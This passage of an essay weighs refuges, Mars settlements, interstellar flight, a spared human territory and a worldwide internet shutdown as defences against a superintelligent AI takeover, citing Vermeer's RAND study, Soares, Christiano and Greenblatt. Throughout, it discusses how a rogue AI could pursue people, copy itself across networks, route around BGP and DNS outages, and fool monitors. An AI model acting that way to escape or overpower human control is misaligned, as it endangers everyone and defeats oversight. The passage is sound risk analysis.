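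Staying small makes the supply problem worse. One reactor design that Jebari considers would run for 30 years without new fuel, but 150 people could not build a replacement. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, thinks that a hundred people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He suggests filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who know how to live with very little. They would not need spare parts, but they would need open land, where an AI could see them.

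The residents would also have to decide when to come out. Baum and his co-authors want refuges to monitor the outside world for this reason, and Jebari suggests that opening the door could require a majority vote. The vote would be unreliable if the AI controlled the news. An AI that suspected people were hiding but could not find them might broadcast that the danger was over, using the voices of people they trusted. Jebari also suggests that a signal such as a stock market collapse could lock the doors automatically at the start of a catastrophe. This would be a poor alarm for an AI takeover, because share prices might keep rising until it happened.

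## Mars and ships to other stars

People who hide from a superintelligent AI anywhere on Earth are still on the same planet as it. Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX partly so that people could live on another planet. In 2012 he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who then visited his factory. Musk told him that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

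Other accounts differ in the details. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) that Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis agreed that Mars could be a refuge, provided superintelligent machines didn't follow the settlers and kill them there. Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair article, whose opening Taylor reprints, makes Musk look less naive. In it, Musk says people could escape to Mars if AI went rogue, and Hassabis, amused, answers that the AI would simply follow.

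Isaacson is probably the best source, since he quotes Hassabis by name and interviewed Musk at length. Hassabis has also told the story to The Guardian. Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work* draws on that interview and dates the meeting to 2014. That is probably too late, because Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January of that year and Musk had invested before then.

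Musk has wavered since. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports that in October 2014 he said Mars would not be a good escape route from AI, because the catastrophe would likely follow people into space. By 2017 he was telling Dowd that in some scenarios it wouldn't follow them. In March 2023 he speculated to Isaacson about how long people had to build a lasting Mars colony before an AI apocalypse, and said that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". In the same conversation he said he was starting an AI company, which became xAI.

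SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported the price and a planned stock market listing. Musk said he wanted to combine AI, rockets and space-based internet in one company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026), and he plans to put data centres in orbit. Another motive was to support xAI financially. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue. SpaceX, which Musk founded to carry people off Earth, now also develops AI, and it may well have AI running in space before it has anyone living on Mars.

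### What a settlement would need

Musk considers a Martian city self-sufficient if it would survive when supply ships stopped coming for any reason, which would include an AI takeover of Earth. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), he put the threshold at about a million people, or 10,000 trips at 100 passengers per ship. The planets line up for an efficient journey only once every 26 months, so he estimated that it would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship to a self-sufficient city.

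Jean-Marc Salotti's *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) estimates that a much smaller group, 110 people, could survive. It compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours that settlers have. In larger groups, people can specialise and share equipment more. But 110 people can't run a modern industry. They might machine a new pump for a greenhouse, but the pump's controller contains a chip, and chip factories on Earth depend on thousands of specialised suppliers.

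People on Earth who ran out of computer chips could fall back on farming, but settlers on Mars would need working machinery just to breathe. Nobody has shown that a sealed habitat can support people indefinitely. In 1991 eight people shut themselves into Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Within about 16 months, oxygen had fallen from 21 percent of the air to roughly 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. Nobody knows whether women can safely carry children in Martian gravity either, which is 38 percent of Earth's. If settlers couldn't raise children, the settlement would eventually die out.

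No human has been to Mars. In February 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which he thought possible in under ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. He still hoped to start building the Martian city in five to seven years.

Those dates look late compared with forecasts of advanced AI. Hassabis sees a "very good chance" of artificial general intelligence within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he expects AI to far exceed the sum of human intelligence within ten years, according to futurexlab's Japanese translation, *イーロン・マスク インタビュー(全文)* (2026). On Musk's figures, superintelligence comes by about 2036 and the Martian city in 2046 at the earliest. If the city takes 40 years from a first ship in the early 2030s, as his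 older estimate implies, it would come about 35 years after superintelligence.

Both men stand to gain from optimistic dates, and Musk has a long record of missing his. But he has been too optimistic about both rockets and AI, so correcting for that moves both sets of dates later and doesn't obviously close the gap between them.

AI might speed up the building of ships and habitats. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes Hassabis predicting an era, beginning in 2030, in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". If AI made that possible, it would presumably also have designed the ships and written the software that ran the habitats, so people who wanted to get away from AI would be trusting it with their air supply.

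### Why distance helps less against an AI

Distance is a good defence against a pandemic. The journey to Mars takes six to nine months, so with most diseases an infected passenger would fall ill long before landing, and the settlers could refuse to let anyone from the ship in. Distance also helps in a war, because governments aim their missiles at one another's cities and have none built to hit Mars.

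Machines can travel through space far more easily than people can. They need no food, air or return trip, and they can be switched off for years. Only robots have reached Mars so far, and NASA's Curiosity rover has worked there since 2012. Musk said in 2025 that the first Starship to Mars would carry Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. An AI on Earth might therefore find machines already on Mars that it could use.

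The AI could also transmit itself to Mars. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there, depending on where the planets are, but a whole AI model would take longer because the link's data rate is limited. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data by laser at 25 megabits per second from about 226 million kilometres away, close to the average distance between Earth and Mars. At that rate, a hypothetical but plausible one-terabyte model would arrive in a little under four days. A city of a million people would surely have faster links than a single probe.

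Settlers could protect themselves by switching off their receivers, but they would have to do it before anything harmful arrived, and they would then lose medical advice, software repairs and designs for spare parts from Earth. They would also have to trust every computer they had brought with them. Sabotage that might leave a town on Earth without electricity for a few weeks could stop the air supply on Mars, so an attacker would need much less force to kill everyone there.

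### The pursuit problem

A ship to another star has one advantage over Mars, which is that an AI might not know where to look. But suppose it does. A crew leaves the solar system at a tenth of the speed of light, with a lead of 50 years. They are 5 light years away when the AI sends a machine after them at half the speed of light. The machine gains 0.4 light years on them every year and catches them after 12.5 years, 6.25 light years from home. The general rule, with times measured on Earth, is:

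years to catch = lead × ship's speed ÷ (pursuer's speed − ship's speed)

| Ship's speed (light = 1) | Pursuer's speed | Lead | Years until caught | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 years | 12.5 | 6.25 light years |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 years | 50 | 25 light years |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 50 years | 5.6 | 5.6 light years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 years | 200 | 100 light years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any | never, unless the ship stops | – |

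Quadrupling the lead only quadruples the time until capture. The crew gain far more by flying nearly as fast as their pursuer. Present technology cannot reach anything near these speeds. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has been flying since 1977 and is now about one light day away. A machine leaving Earth at half the speed of light could catch it in about two days.

A crewed ship is likely to be slower than a machine chasing it because it is so heavy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a technological civilisation might spread between galaxies, puts a ship with human couples, life support and a factory at thousands of tons. It assumes that a self-copying machine with its own AI could weigh 30 grams. Both must carry fuel to brake at their destination. To stop from half the speed of light with a fusion rocket, the 30-gram machine needs a launch mass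 of about 20 kilograms, nearly 700 times its own weight. At the same ratio, a 5,000-ton crewed ship would need a launch mass of about 3.4 million tons. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would need only about 16,000 tons. The crew therefore has a much stronger reason to go slowly than the machine does.

The pursuer may not need to brake, because it could hit the ship instead. In the first example, it closes on the ship at about 42% of the speed of light, allowing for relativity. One kilogram hitting the ship at that speed would release as much energy as a two-megaton bomb. The crew could try to dodge if they saw the pursuer coming.

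Sooner or later the crew would also want to stop. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would take about 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. If the AI launched a machine eight years after they arrived, the machine would reach them eight and a half years after launch, when the settlers had been building for less than 17 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg also calculate how quickly a civilisation could gather the energy for such launches. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet, and turn the metal into more solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each batch would power the mining for the next. If a batch takes five years to process and place in orbit, the machines would take Mercury apart in just over 31 years, most of it in the last four. About half an hour of the finished collectors' output could launch 231 million probes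 at half the speed of light, two for every galaxy within reach at that speed.

An AI with that kind of power wouldn't have to chase anyone. According to the paper, a dominant group could stop others from escaping by getting everywhere first and having "police probes" waiting at the destinations. Keeping the course secret would then do little to help the crew, since only roughly 10,000 to 15,000 stars are within 100 light years.

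The paper describes one way to escape permanently. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Fugitives who travelled at nearly the speed of light towards the edge of the reachable universe could settle somewhere that a later pursuer, travelling at the same speed, could never reach. But they would have to be about as fast as the AI's machines, which the paper describes as more plausible for a civilisation already spread over several stars. The trip would also take billions of years, which a frozen embryo might conceivably survive but a family in a spaceship would not.

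The paper is about what known physics permits, and its authors assume that AI and self-copying machines will be available within the next few millennia. They name the density of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of rockets as their weakest assumptions. Dust is much thicker inside a galaxy, where even a small grain can destroy a fast probe, so a pursuer might have to slow down or send many probes. This would help a fleeing crew somewhat, but they would still need a starship, and to have a 50-year lead over an AI that arrives in 2036, they would have needed to leave in 1986.

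### What Mars could still protect against

Deccan Herald reports that Musk has called a Mars colony "life insurance of life collectively", and for some dangers the description is fair. A self-sufficient city on Mars would survive an asteroid that killed everyone on Earth, and probably an engineered pandemic too. Refuges on Earth could provide much of this protection sooner and for less money, but they would not survive an impact that melted the planet's surface.

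A settlement away from Earth might outlast some AIs, such as the kind RAND described that would soon shut down without human maintainers. Another AI might have goals only on Earth, for example if a government had built it to defeat rivals in a war and given it no instructions about other planets. It is hard to predict whether an AI that could reach a group of people would bother to do so. A Mars city with a million people and its own chip industry could build another superintelligence, so the settlers would look more threatening to an AI as they became more able to survive alone.

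### Deudney's objection

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks expanding into space would make disaster more likely. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that advocates of space expansion consider the dangers it might help people escape but overlook those it would create. Rockets have always been weapons as well as vehicles, and engineers who could nudge an asteroid away from Earth could also nudge one towards it. He expects people in settlements across the solar system to grow apart from those on Earth, in politics and eventually in biology, and the two groups to become rivals with very destructive weapons.

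He also worries that settlers would develop technologies that governments on Earth had agreed to restrain, including superintelligence. A laboratory on a distant moon would be hard to inspect. If people on Earth banned dangerous AI, the ban might last only until somebody built one elsewhere. By Hassabis's reasoning, that AI could then travel to Earth.

Wars between planets are a long way off, because they need populated planets, and settlers who depended on Earth for spare parts would be foolish to attack it. Deudney could answer that the settlers would become dangerous at about the time they became self-sufficient, which is also when they would first be useful as a backup. His point about AI is more pressing, because companies don't need a Martian city to put computers beyond easy reach. When SpaceX announced the merger, it said the combined company's mission was to "make a sentient sun",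 according to *xAI Blasts Off*. Data centres in orbit would run on sunlight, and nobody could walk in and switch them off.

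## A small human territory that the AI leaves alone

If a superintelligent AI had no interest in pursuing people, they could live openly on an island or a continent while it ran everything else, much as a small country can survive beside a large one that doesn't think it worth invading. Those who find this plausible argue that sparing people would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so even a very slight reason to do it would be enough. Some add that people could provide that reason by working for the AI or trading with it.

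### The price of sparing people

Nate Soares of MIRI argued against this hope in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He said that an AI with no concern for people would kill them, because it could use the energy in living things and would eventually take the sunlight as well. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that Soares should have put numbers on the argument. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources.

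Most of that gain would come from speed. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by about a month. If an AI with cosmic ambitions would lose everything by waiting ten billion years, and the loss built up evenly over that time, a month's delay would lose it about 1 part in 120 billion. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more on protecting the environment or on respecting gods they doubt exist.

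Leaving people a small territory would take so little of an AI's resources that a very weak preference for doing so would be enough. An AI might pick up such a preference in training, since developers train it on human writing and reward it for helping people. It might also expect something in return from others, such as aliens it meets later who would like humans to exist. A stranger possibility is that people who kept control of their own AI in some other part of reality could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat humans kindly. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people in case it was.

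Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values completely. He also doubts that an AI that cared a little would care about people as they are. Humans trying to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and greatly change the animals to do so. An AI might likewise replace people with an improved version. He gives a low probability to the outcome in which people live on with a small share of space and limited technology.

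Ryan Greenblatt offered more detailed guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and speculative. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80 percent chance that such a motive would be enough. Together, these give roughly a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and other ways to die, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average, and cause extinction about a quarter of the time.

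A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions could not put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people above 10 to 15 percent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 15 lowers his overall estimate from 70 percent to 12, so the estimate depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure. The reader argued that if developers had managed to give an AI real concern for people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. That argument seems too simple, because training might produce enough concern to stop an AI from exterminating people but not enough to stop it from taking power.

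### A gap for the sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue more simply that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagined an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, and asked what it would lose by leaving a gap for Earth.

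The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled 149.6 million kilometres to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of that radius, and Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

(π × 6,371²) ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

That is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares it to the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. He puts the fortune at $170 billion, so the share is about $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger just because the stranger asks.

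If an AI has any use for more energy, it would do slightly worse by leaving the gap, and it has no reason to accept even a slight loss if nothing in its goals favours the people on the other side. It is also unlikely to leave the gap by chance. If Arnault spent his money on random things at $77 each, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and the number of possible purchases is far larger. Rich people spend $77 on odd things only when they want them.

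The gap could also cost more than $77, since that figure assumes the gap follows Earth around the Sun, with each collector turning aside at the right moment. If the AI instead left a permanent gap along the whole of Earth's orbit, it would lose at least 4 parts in 100,000 of the sunlight, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's money. He could afford that too, though the amount would no longer be negligible.

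Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI were content with a few power stations, companies would not settle for it. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it. His point about companies is persuasive while they are still free to build AI, but less so if an AI with modest aims is already in charge and prevents anyone from building a second.

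Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could spare the resources to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1 part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farming takes much more, because crops capture so little of the light, but the total is still tiny. An AI that cared about people could look after them even in a much smaller solar system. He and Christiano broadly agree that keeping people alive would take few resources, but they disagree about whether an AI is likely to have any wish to do it.

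### Trading with a superintelligence

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks people would be worth keeping for their work. He notes that they already build AI's server farms and power supplies, and do it cheaply. He also expects AI to prefer the cold vacuum of space to a wet planet. People's usefulness would protect them only until machines could do the same jobs.

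Economists have a better argument, based on comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this principle to AI. Computing power is limited, so an AI that uses it for one task can't use it for another, and the AI may do best to leave some tasks to people.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with two goods. The figures are the energy, in joules, needed to make one of each:

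| | Hamburger | Cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI | 5 | 20 |

The AI is far better at making both hamburgers and videos. But it could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses to make a video, while a person could make only one. Suppose the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. Both are better off, because the person spends 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 he would have needed to make the hamburgers himself, and the AI spends 10 joules on hamburgers instead of 20 on a video.

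The AI saves 10 joules by trading with the person, but it could take the person's 10,000 joules instead, which would be enough to make 500 videos. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that people who already have some protection from an AI can expect it to trade with them, but that trade does not protect people who have none.

Even without theft, the person might starve. The AI will never pay more than 20 joules for a video, because it can make one for that. If the person had no land or energy of his own and sold 100 videos a day, he would earn at most 2,000 joules, enough to run his body for 20 seconds. He could eat well at the table's price of 5 joules per hamburger, but nobody could make one for that, because a real hamburger contains about a million joules of food energy.

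Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion with a standard economic model in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker would add to output. If AI can do every job, each new AI is in effect another worker, and each adds less than the last once land and energy become scarce. Land that grows food could hold computers instead, so food would become more expensive as wages fell. Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what people need to live, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. He thinks rapid innovation could keep wages up for a while.

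The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful about jobs, but according to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he accepts that the argument from comparative advantage can fail if people and AI compete for something scarce, such as energy. People might not need wages, however. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue that most people could become much richer even as their wages collapsed, because they also have income from sources such as investments. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this view. Their argument also depends on whoever runs the economy respecting human property, including the territory itself.

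A population kept for its labour can shrink sharply when that labour no longer covers the cost of upkeep, as happened with working horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Soares notes that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about land, arguing that Europeans could trade with Native Americans but could still value the land more than anything its inhabitants had to sell.

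### Reasons to go after harmless people

People left alone in a small territory could still build a rival superintelligence, even if they had no weapons and no wish to fight. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them constantly while they tried to fool its monitors.

Christiano thinks this danger is real when the AI is weak and has barely won. He argues that a strong AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to below one in a billion. Another participant suggested that it would have the resources for several superintelligent police officers per human. A territory policed this way might survive for a long time, but its people probably couldn't run a chip factory, and perhaps couldn't keep a computer that the AI hadn't inspected.

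An AI could also destroy the territory without making any decision about the people in it. Christiano considers damage to Earth's climate from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than a shell of collectors around the Sun. Waste heat alone could do enough damage. People now use about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If an AI's industry on Earth started at that level and doubled its energy use every year, using fusion or some other source besides sunlight, its waste heat after ten years would equal about a sixth of the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, and melting ice and other feedbacks would add to the warming. The AI could avoid this by moving its industry into space early, but the mines and factories it would start with are on Earth.

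An AI with a small motive to spare people might still take their land. Greenblatt points out that an AI could boil the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Keeping Earth intact would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. An AI that wanted only to prevent human deaths, using as few resources as possible, would have little reason to leave people any territory.

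Competition between AIs would make this worse. Christiano thinks that if people died after an AI takeover, the most likely cause would be fighting between powerful AIs. A few days' delay would hardly matter to AIs as a group but could decide a war between two of them, so each might seize any land or power stations it could reach. Soares doesn't expect long wars, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Greenblatt adds that an AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or might never get around to helping people. Human organisations are similarly bad at carrying out tiny aims that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work.

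### Gorillas and the North Sentinelese

People could easily exterminate gorillas but haven't. Mountain gorillas in central Africa have recovered from several hundred in the 1980s to just over 1,000 because rangers patrol the forest and vets treat them. Tourists provide much of the money for this. Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo, most of which lack such close protection, have lost more than half their numbers since the 1990s. The people responsible wanted meat, minerals or farmland, and few had anything against gorillas. Some gorillas die in snares that hunters set for antelope.

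Christiano could fairly cite the rangers as evidence that a powerful species will use a little of its resources to protect a weak one. Yudkowsky could answer that the rangers are there because some people love gorillas, and that gorillas do badly where nobody funds their protection. Both would be right about gorillas, but the comparison doesn't show whether an AI would care enough about humans to protect them.

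The North Sentinelese are a closer match for people in a territory. They live on a small, forested Indian island in the Bay of Bengal. There may be 50 to 200 of them, and they hunt, gather and fish. They have attacked many of the outsiders who have landed. Indian law forbids anyone to approach the island, and India patrols the waters around it. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. India did not prosecute them and left his body on the island.

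The Sentinelese can stop a missionary with arrows, but they could not stop the Indian navy. In 1880 a British officer took six of them to Port Blair, where the two adults fell ill and died. In the late 20th century Indian anthropologists visited with gifts of coconuts, until the government ended the trips in the 1990s. The islanders had grown no stronger since 1880, but a different government now ruled the region and its policy had changed. The Great Andamanese, who lived on larger islands nearby, numbered several thousand when the British founded a penal colony there in 1858. Disease and the loss of their land reduced them to a few dozen.

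An AI might lack India's reasons for leaving the Sentinelese alone. India has little use for the island, and its citizens can see the islanders as fellow human beings. Courts, journalists and campaigners would object if the government sent in settlers. The islanders could never build anything that threatened India. A territory full of former engineers would be more of a threat to an AI, and it might be on land that the AI could use.

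### Living by permission

People in a spared territory would depend on the AI continuing to want them there, or on a commitment it could not easily undo. They might influence this a little by staying unthreatening and accepting inspections. But the AI's motive for sparing them would have to come mostly from its training before the takeover, when developers could still shape what it cared about. If the developers failed, people could not correct the mistake by moving to an island afterwards.

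The territory's safety would also depend on the AI's successors. The AI might redesign itself, or share power with other AIs that wanted the land, and a policy that required almost no sacrifice at first could come to require a large one. The protection would need upkeep as well. If collectors around the Sun drifted out of place and nobody corrected them, they could slowly darken the Earth even if nobody had decided to harm people. The residents might notice the light changing, but they would have to ask the AI to fix it.

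They would also have given up dispersion, which RAND counted on to keep some people alive. Everyone would be in one place, and the AI would know where. If the AI changed its mind, they would have no time to scatter and probably nowhere to go.

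## Shutting down the internet worldwide

People who don't want to depend on an AI's goodwill could try to cut its connections before it wins. If it had spread from one data centre to computers all over the world, they might have to shut down the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined whether the United States could do this, and whether it could instead use nuclear explosions in space or other AI systems. Vermeer, who had also worked on RAND's extinction study, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

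Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread across the world or soon will, and that the authorities have judged it an imminent and catastrophic threat. He also assumes that the United States has to act alone, with no time to negotiate. The AI in his scenario might control physical machines and be able to run without human maintainers. He leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. By the time a government was sure enough to consider shutting down the internet, it would probably have used up most of its warning time.

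### Routes between networks

The internet is a collection of separate networks, each belonging to an organisation such as a phone company, a university or a cloud provider. A message from a laptop in Lagos to a server in Toronto may cross several of them. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver to, and the neighbours pass the information on. Routers, the machines that direct traffic, use these announcements to choose a path. This system is the border gateway protocol, or BGP.

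A small group of companies, called Tier 1 providers, own the backbone of the internet. If they all withdrew their route announcements at once, Vermeer expects that almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of them at the same time, most are probably based abroad, and nobody publishes a definitive list. Monitoring systems in other networks would also detect the sudden loss of routes, and might automatically reverse or filter out the changes.

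People need public announcements so that any computer can reach any other without planning the path. An AI that controlled machines in many smaller networks could plan its own paths and pass data from one of its machines to the next. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might find this easy, which would defeat the purpose of the shutdown.

### Names and addresses

The domain name system, or DNS, translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another. Thirteen root servers at the top of the system direct queries towards the right part of it. Twelve organisations operate these servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world.

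Vermeer considers this the easier target for the United States. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters there, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The US government would still have to take control of all 12 operators and every copy of their servers. Many other servers store recent answers, so domain names would keep working for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after about a day.

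A fault in Germany on 5 May 2026 gave some idea of what people would experience. During routine maintenance, the registry for web addresses ending in .de began producing invalid digital signatures. According to *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), servers worldwide that checked the signatures rejected every request for a .de site. Pages failed to load, emails bounced and apps timed out, although the cables and the websites' own computers were still working.

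A program that already had the numerical addresses could have kept using them. People designed DNS because they are bad at remembering numbers, but an AI could prepare for its loss by storing a list of addresses. The addresses of a million machines would take up a few megabytes, about as much as a photograph, though some would go out of date.

### Cables and exchange points

Cutting the physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around. Companies connect their networks and exchange traffic in buildings called internet exchange points. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99 percent of the traffic between continents. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,500 active exchange points and, as of early 2025, more than 600 active or planned cables.

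Traffic is much more concentrated than those numbers suggest. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. In a country with few cables, even one fault can have a large effect. In January 2026, a problem on a single undersea cable reduced traffic in the Republic of Congo to 82 percent below its expected level, according to *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a review by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

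Large data centres tend to be in better-connected places, where much of the traffic could take another route. Disconnecting every exchange point would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every country would have to agree. Even then, Vermeer expects traffic to slow rather than stop, because satellites and the private cables of large technology companies bypass the exchanges.

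Slower traffic would make it harder for an AI to copy itself, because AI models are large files. It would hinder coordination less, because ten pages of instructions take up a few tens of kilobytes, which even a very poor connection can carry in seconds. Copies of the same AI might also have agreed in advance what to do if they lost contact.

### An AI cut off from the network is still running

Even a perfect shutdown would leave every copy of the AI on the computers it had already reached, with whatever power and machinery it controlled there. Vermeer therefore says that a shutdown could contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it. People would have to find and remove the copies by other means, and organise the work without the internet.

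Inspectors would have to find every copy of the AI, because a single missed copy could spread again once people reconnected the networks. If 10,000 computers held copies and inspectors had a 99.99 percent chance of catching each one, they would have only a 37 percent chance of catching them all. Nobody would know for certain when it was safe to reconnect.

Facebook's outage in October 2021 was a small example of the coordination problem. During maintenance, a faulty command disconnected the company's data centres, and the routes to its name servers disappeared. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours. The engineers' own tools depended on the failed network, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. The repair took this long even though they knew what they were looking for and had no adversary working against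 them.

A government would need time to decide before it began a shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the United States and recommend a response. If a real discussion took several days, an AI could use that time to make more copies of itself.

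Another AI might be better than people at finding and removing the copies. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would try to delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than his other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might also escape human control. It would need a network to travel through, so people would have to send it out before a shutdown.

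### Nuclear explosions in space

A government could try to destroy computers instead of disconnecting them. A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires and electronic components. Near full strength, the pulse can induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre piece of metal, enough to ruin small components.

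A strong pulse covers a surprisingly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75 percent of the maximum field over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. The United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover its own territory, not counting Alaska and Hawaii. To cover a tenth of the world's land, it would need about 150:

150,000,000 km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

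The US has thousands of warheads, but it may not have enough with suitable designs and missiles. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

Nobody knows how much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do to a modern data centre, and the only conclusive test would be to set one off. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Long wires pick up far more energy than short ones, so power lines are more exposed than computers inside a building. A slower part of the pulse could also do catastrophic damage to power grids.

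Such an attack might therefore hurt people more than the AI. Vermeer gives the example of an AI with shielded robots, or with backups it could use to restore itself. After the attack, people would have to fight it without most of their computers, telephones and electricity.

Other nuclear powers might also retaliate, because the United States would be crippling their infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Without prior communication, this would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they would have little reason to believe that the target was a computer program. Pauses between the explosions would give them time to fire back. An AI that wanted people dead might welcome the exchange. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met.

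### What happens when countries go offline

Nobody has shut down the whole internet, but governments often shut down parts of it. In *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, the digital rights group Access Now counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Many are short. Ohlsen records that in April 2026 Sudan imposed ten shutdowns of about three and a half hours each to stop students from cheating in exams.

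An outage that began on 29 September 2025 left people across Afghanistan without internet, mobile calls or text messages for 48 hours, according to the United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025). The National's *Mobile and internet networks return to Afghanistan after nationwide shutdown* (2025) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at less than 1 percent of normal. Taliban officials denied imposing a ban and blamed decaying cables, though they had been restricting broadband in several provinces for weeks.

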